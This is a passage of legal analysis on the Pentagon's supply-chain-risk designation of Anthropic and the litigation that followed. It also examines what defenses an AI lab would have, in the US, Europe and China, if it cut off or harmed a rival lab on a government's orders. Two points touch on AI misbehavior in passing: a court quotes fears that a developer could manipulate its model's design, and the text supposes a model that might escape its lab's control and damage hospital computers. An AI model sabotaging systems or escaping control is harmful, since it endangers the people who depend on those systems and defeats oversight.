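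The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The designation relied on a procurement law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging such systems. The Pentagon also designated the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

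In response to the broader ban, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Anthropic feared the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

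Lin temporarily blocked the two directives and the first designation on March 26. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own models. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Lin called that ban a "secondary boycott" and granted a permanent injunction, though the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers.

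The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still classified Anthropic as a risk for the defense industry after the ruling.

It could do so because the second designation was still in force. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the 2018 law, had refused in April to suspend it. *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit* (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026) points out the tension between that refusal and Lin's March injunction.

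On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found ample support for treating Claude as a risk in the department's information systems, including when contractors put it there.

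On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

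### What a contractor could plead

Suppose a defense contractor had promised to pay Anthropic $10 million a year to use Claude for ordinary office work, and canceled the day after Hegseth's post. If Anthropic sued for breach of contract, the contractor would first look for a clause that let it cancel. Without one, its best defense would be that it had obeyed a government order in good faith, even though the order was invalid.

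Lin's ruling supports part of that defense, because it suggests that a contractor could reasonably have taken Hegseth's post seriously. The government had argued that the post had no legal effect because he obviously lacked the power to impose such a ban. Lin disagreed because Hegseth, as head of the department, had demanded immediate compliance and could enforce the demand by quietly refusing to hire violators.

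But Anthropic could reply that the contractor had a choice. Nobody threatened it with a fine or prison, and losing a profitable customer does not usually excuse breaking a contract with someone else. Good faith would also require the contractor to try to find out what the order meant, such as by asking a contracting officer. A contractor that suspended payments for a month would have a better case than one that signed a three-year deal with Anthropic's competitor.

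The excuse also weakened over time. During the March court proceedings, the Justice Department said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The March 26 injunction, which the Department of Energy has posted, then barred Pentagon officials and anyone acting "in concert or participation" with them from enforcing the ban. A contractor would not violate that injunction if it stopped buying Claude for its own reasons, but it might if it helped officials continue the boycott.

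A contractor that removed Claude from Pentagon systems would be in a much better position, because the D.C. Circuit has upheld the designation that covers those systems. If the full court reversed that decision, the contractor could still argue that it had followed a formal order that a court had approved at the time.

None of these arguments protects a company as well as a statutory shield. Section 707 would not apply, because Hegseth did not issue the ban under the Defense Production Act. If Lab A cut off Lab B's computing because of a similar post, it could raise the contract defense, but that defense would not defeat a Sherman Act claim. Lab A would also have more trouble proving good faith than an ordinary contractor, because it stood to gain Lab B's customers.

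### When a company counts as the government

The Constitution generally restrains governments, so a private company does not violate the First Amendment by refusing to serve its critics. Courts make an exception when the government is responsible for what the company did. Under *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the government can be responsible if it compels a particular action or acts jointly with the company. Official approval or a request isn't enough if the company makes its own decision. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that Twitter was not a government actor when it removed posts that a California agency had flagged.

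To excuse breaking its contract, Lab A would want to prove that officials left it no choice, but the same evidence would help Lab B argue that the cutoff was government action. If officials had targeted Lab B for criticizing them, Lab B could then accuse Lab A of violating the First Amendment.

A company that acts for the federal government mostly risks an injunction. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner could not sue a private prison company working for the federal government for damages over a constitutional violation. Lab B could more easily sue the officials for an order to stop. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The NRA brought that claim against the regulator, not the insurers.

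A company that helps a state government has less protection, because a federal civil rights law allows damages against people who violate the Constitution under state authority. Private defendants usually cannot claim the qualified immunity that officials have, but several appeals courts have allowed them a good-faith defense. Many states let public-sector unions collect fees from workers who had not joined, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Janus v. AFSCME* in 2018. Workers then sued to get their money back, and the unions won with this defense because they had relied on state statutes and a 1977 Supreme Court precedent.

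A lab that relied on a phone call could not expect the same treatment, because the unions had done what the country's highest court had said was lawful. Good faith is harder to show without a statute or ruling to rely on, particularly when the lab profits from what it is asked to do.

### Indemnity under Public Law 85-804

A lab that expects lawsuits could ask the government to agree in advance to pay for them. Contracting officers usually cannot promise that, as Hercules found when it tried to recover its Agent Orange settlement. Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, creates an exception by letting the President authorize defense agencies to make contracts without following the usual procurement laws when this would help the national defense. Under an executive order, agencies can use the statute to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks, even if Congress has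 not set aside money to pay the claims.

A senior official must approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk. Agencies have mostly used this power for dangers that insurers won't fully cover, such as accidents with nuclear materials or missile fuel. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, President George W. Bush extended this power to the Department of Health and Human Services, which needed drugs and vaccines against bioterrorism.

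An AI lab could make a plausible request for indemnity for some work. If the Pentagon hired Lab A to test a model that might escape the lab's control and damage hospitals' computers, the risk might well count as unusually hazardous. The indemnity would then cover the hospitals' claims beyond what Lab A's insurance paid.

The standard indemnity clause may not cover deliberate harm to Lab B. It covers claims for death, injury, and damaged or lost property, including loss of the property's use. A wiped training run might qualify as damaged property, but the profits Lab B lost in a boycott probably would not. The clause also excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers. If Lab A's chief executive approved a break-in after its lawyers warned that it was a crime, the government would have a good reason not to pay.

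## Foreign courts and foreign governments

American immunities and defenses, including those Congress enacts, do not bind courts in other countries. In *Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a nation's jurisdiction within its own territory is "exclusive and absolute", and that only the nation's own consent can limit it. By the same principle, if a company acts for a foreign government and is then sued in the United States, American law determines whether that government's wishes excuse the company's conduct.

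Contracts are a partial exception. If Lab A and a foreign customer agree that California law governs their contract, a foreign judge would normally apply that law to a claim for breach, probably including any federal statute that excuses the breach. Companies can't choose the law for competition claims this way. European courts generally apply the law of the country whose market the conduct affected.

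### NSO's claim to a government's immunity

NSO Group, a private Israeli company, licenses Pegasus, spyware that lets government agencies secretly extract data from phones. In October 2019 WhatsApp and its parent company, Facebook, sued NSO in California. They alleged that NSO had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 devices, violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service.

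NSO answered that it had been acting for foreign governments, and named Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico as customers. It invoked an immunity that judges had developed for foreign officials acting in their official capacity, though it did not claim to be a foreign state itself. The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, rejected the claim. NSO could appeal immediately because a foreign state's immunity is an immunity from suit.

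The Ninth Circuit ruled unanimously against NSO in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021). Judge Danielle Forrest reasoned that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 determines which entities can claim a foreign state's immunity. The Act covers governments, their organs and companies in which they own a majority, and NSO was none of these. Even foreign governments have no immunity under the Act for their commercial activities, so it would be strange if a private company could claim broader immunity than the government it worked for. Forrest also found no documented case of the State Department recommending this kind of immunity for a foreign private company. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

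An American lab would be in an even weaker position, because the Act's definition of a foreign state's agencies excludes companies incorporated in the United States. Lab A therefore could not qualify even if a foreign government bought most of its shares.

In one older decision, *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit granted immunity to an American security company that had denied a woman a promotion on Saudi Arabia's instructions. Forrest doubted that much of its reasoning survives. *Menocal* adds to that doubt by rejecting the *Butters* premise that American contractors share their own government's immunity.

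### The verdict and the injunction

Hamilton found NSO liable in late 2024. After a six-day trial in 2025, a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*. That October, Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to $4,002,471 (MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025)), nine times the compensation. Courthouse News' *Israeli spyware company blocked from WhatsApp* (2025) reports that she applied that limit because she lacked a sufficient basis to find NSO's behavior "particularly egregious".

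A lab that disables a rival's training run could owe much more than the small final sum in the WhatsApp case. WhatsApp's compensatory damages were low, but a ruined run could cost tens of millions of dollars. Any punitive damages under state law would be added to that, though judges usually allow a lower ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when the compensatory damages are already large.

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, but the order does not cover NSO's government customers. NSO asked for a stay, arguing that it would have to destroy code and might go out of business. CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work* reports that NSO also complained that Hamilton had refused to exempt work for American law enforcement, so the FBI could not license any existing version of Pegasus. NSO cited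 the computer-crime statute's exception for lawfully authorized law enforcement and intelligence work. Hamilton denied the stay in December 2025, finding that NSO had not made a strong showing that it would succeed on liability (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025)).

The computer-crime exception does not mention foreign agencies, so a lab that broke into a rival's systems for Bahrain could not rely on it.

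WhatsApp has had trouble enforcing the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO testing. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods for fear of helping spyware companies avoid them. An AI lab trying to prove a second intrusion might also have to choose between revealing its detection methods and risking a similar refusal.

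NSO has appealed the rulings on liability, the injunction and damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It was still filing briefs on August 17 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), and no decision had been reported by early December.

### Foreign sovereign compulsion

A company that faces an antitrust claim over what it did for a foreign government can raise a defense called foreign sovereign compulsion. It must show that the government's order compelled the violation and that disobeying would have created a significant risk of substantial penalties. Some courts also expect the company to have tried in good faith to comply with American law, for example by asking that government to relax the order.

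A Delaware judge accepted the defense in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), which resembles the first test case. Oil companies had refused to supply a refinery because the Venezuelan government forbade it. The government closely supervised their sales and could suspend their right to export oil.

A company is not immune merely because a foreign government permitted or encouraged its conduct. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), a company had served as Canada's exclusive wartime purchasing agent for vanadium. Canadian law permitted its conduct, but no Canadian official had told it to stop buying from the plaintiff, so the defense failed. In *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927), American banks could not rely on Mexican laws that they had persuaded officials to adopt. A lab that asked a foreign ministry to exclude its rival would have the same difficulty relying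 on the ministry's action.

### The vitamin C cartel

Compulsion can be hard to tell from encouragement when a government tells companies to cooperate and leaves the details to them. By 2001 Chinese companies supplied about 60 percent of the world's vitamin C. American buyers sued four of the manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices. The companies generally did not deny fixing prices, but argued that Chinese law had required them to. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court.

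The trial judge thought the companies had acted voluntarily. In 2013 a jury found against Hebei Welcome and its parent company, the two defendants that had not settled. After the damages were trebled, they owed about $147.8 million. The Second Circuit reversed in 2016 because it believed it had to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law if that account was reasonable.

The Supreme Court disagreed 9–0 in 2018, ruling that judges must give "respectful consideration" to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. One reason for caution was that China had told the World Trade Organization that it gave up export administration of vitamin C in 2002. The justices did not decide whether Chinese law conflicted with American antitrust law, according to the Congressional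 Research Service's *Who Interprets Foreign Law in U.S. Federal Courts?*

The companies won again in the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), this time by 2–1. The judges disagreed about how much Chinese law had required. Exporters needed an official seal on their contracts, which they could get only by charging at least an agreed minimum of $3.35 per kilogram. But the manufacturers also tried to agree on much higher prices, including $9.20 at a meeting in June 2003. Judge Richard Wesley, dissenting, argued that anything above the minimum was the companies' own choice. The majority found that Chinese law also required the companies to coordinate market prices, even though it did not set those prices and the companies often failed to agree on them.

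The majority relied on international comity rather than foreign sovereign compulsion. Comity is a principle of respect for other countries' laws, and it can lead judges to read an American statute more narrowly. The majority required a "true conflict", meaning that the companies could not obey both countries' laws, but it did not require severe penalties for disobedience. It then weighed other factors, including the companies' nationality, where they had acted and the effect on foreign relations. It left the compulsion defense undecided, partly because it would have had to predict how China would have punished a refusal.

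*Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham law journal, calls the decision "a grave precedent" for American plaintiffs. The ruling is generous. It excused companies because of a general instruction to coordinate, even though they had tried to charge nearly three times the price the government enforced.

Courts are unlikely to be as generous to an American lab. Suppose the United Arab Emirates orders Lab A to stop renting servers in Abu Dhabi to Lab B, and threatens to revoke Lab A's operating license if it refuses. Lab A would have a good compulsion defense to an antitrust claim over the cutoff. If the order also covered servers in Virginia, the defense would probably fail for those, because 2017 Justice Department and FTC guidelines normally limit it to conduct that can take place entirely within the foreign government's territory. Comity wouldn't help much either, because Lab A is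 American and would be acting in the United States.

### State compulsion in European competition law

A rival could sue an American lab abroad over actions the lab took for the U.S. government. European Union competition law can apply even if the lab never acts in Europe. In *Intel v. Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law covers foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

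EU competition law applies only to what companies do on their own initiative. The leading case, *Commission and France v. Ladbroke Racing* (1997), arose from a bookmaker's complaint about the French horse-racing companies' joint monopoly on off-course betting. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules do not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes any possibility of competing. If the law leaves companies some room to compete, the rules still apply to the choices they make within it. Parker immunity, by contrast, can cover conduct that a US state merely permits.

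*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), known as *CIF*, concerned a 1923 Italian law under which match manufacturers belonged to a consortium that divided production among them, while the state set prices. A German manufacturer complained that it could hardly sell matches in Italy. The Court held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard national legislation that conflicted with EU competition law. The authority could not punish companies for what the legislation had required of them in the past, but they would lose this protection once the authority's decision to disregard the legislation became final. If the legislation had only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority could punish past conduct, but had to take the legislation into account when setting the penalty.

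For required conduct, this protection is close to what Section 707 provides when an order is invalid. It also applies against private plaintiffs, so a rival could not collect damages for the earlier period.

### American orders in European cases

*Ladbroke* and *CIF* both concerned the laws of EU member states. The Court of Justice has not clearly decided whether an order from a government outside the EU has the same effect.

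In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), the European Court of Justice did not decide whether a foreign government's order can excuse a breach of European competition law. American exporters accused of coordinating prices relied on the Webb–Pomerene Act, a 1918 law that exempts export associations from American antitrust law. The Court replied that the Act permits such associations but does not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both American and European law.

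The reasoning in *Ladbroke* supports extending the defense to orders from governments outside the EU. An executive who could go to prison for refusing has as little choice when the order comes from Washington as when it comes from Rome. But EU law overrides the laws of its member states, so authorities can disregard an Italian statute that conflicts with it. They have no such power over American law, so extending the defense would let a foreign government suspend competition rules inside Europe. A European court might compromise by finding a violation but reducing the fine, and Lab A would be unwise to count on more than that.

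Even if the defense is available, most forms of American direction would not satisfy it:

- A DPA allocation order that names Lab B is the strongest basis, because it leaves Lab A no choice.
- A rated order may leave Lab A free to decide which customer loses capacity.
- A voluntary agreement under Section 708 has the same weakness as the Webb–Pomerene Act, since it excuses companies from American antitrust law without forcing them to join.
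- A telephone call from an official requires nothing.

### The United States' immunity and its contractors

The United States is generally immune in foreign courts for its sovereign acts, such as military operations, but not for its commercial ones. Foreign courts do not automatically extend that immunity to a company the government hires.

The Court of Justice considered a similar claim after a ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued Rina, an Italian group that had inspected and certified the ship on Panama's behalf. Rina claimed Panama's immunity. In *LG v. Rina* (2020), the Court held that immunity would prevent an Italian court from hearing the case only if Rina had exercised public powers, meaning powers beyond those private parties ordinarily have. Acting for a state under delegated authority was not enough.

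Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 has a comparable rule. A body separate from the foreign government is immune only for acts done in the exercise of sovereign authority, and only if the state itself would have been immune. A contractor can meet both *Yearsley* conditions and still fail these tests if its work was purely commercial.

Working for the American government does not reliably protect individuals from foreign prosecutors. In 2009 a court in Milan convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA employees, in their absence over the 2003 kidnapping of an Egyptian cleric in the city.

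### Lab B in Paris

Suppose Lab B is a French company that rents computing from Lab A, and Lab A cuts it off under a Defense Production Act allocation order. Lab A could not claim the United States' immunity, because any company can end a hosting contract. It would have to rely on the uncertain compulsion defense against a competition claim, and on the contract's governing law against a breach claim.

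A break-in might give Lab A a better argument for immunity if American intelligence officers controlled each step and the operation looked like state espionage. A French judge could still see Lab A as a private company that had damaged a competitor's computers. If the judge granted immunity to the United States but not to Lab A, Lab A would be the only remaining defendant. French prosecutors could also bring charges, which a US presidential pardon would not affect.

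The practical danger depends on the extent of Lab A's presence in Europe. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines and can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that offends public policy. But a European court can reach a lab's European offices, bank accounts and customers.

### Lab B in Shanghai

If Lab B is Chinese, the written law on immunity at first looks more favorable to Lab A. China's Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, defines a foreign state to include any organization that the state has authorized to exercise sovereign power and that acts on that authorization. A private contractor could fit this definition, whereas the Ninth Circuit reads the American statute to exclude private companies altogether.

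Lab A would still have to show that it was exercising sovereign power, which is hard for an ordinary cutoff of computing. The Chinese law also allows reciprocal treatment of a country that gives China less immunity than China gives that country. Lab B could cite *WhatsApp v. NSO* to argue that American courts would deny immunity to a Chinese contractor and that Lab A should therefore not receive it.

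China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers foreign conduct that restricts competition in the Chinese market. Chinese judges have no duty to excuse that conduct because American law required it, although the Second Circuit wrote in the vitamin C case that the US government would "undoubtedly expect" a Chinese court to accept that defense from American companies that fixed prices.

An order based on sanctions could leave Lab A worse off in China than no order would. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organizations, and lets the victims sue for compensation. If the Treasury ordered Lab A to cut off Lab B, Lab A could cite its compliance as a defense in California, but Lab B could sue it in Shanghai for complying.
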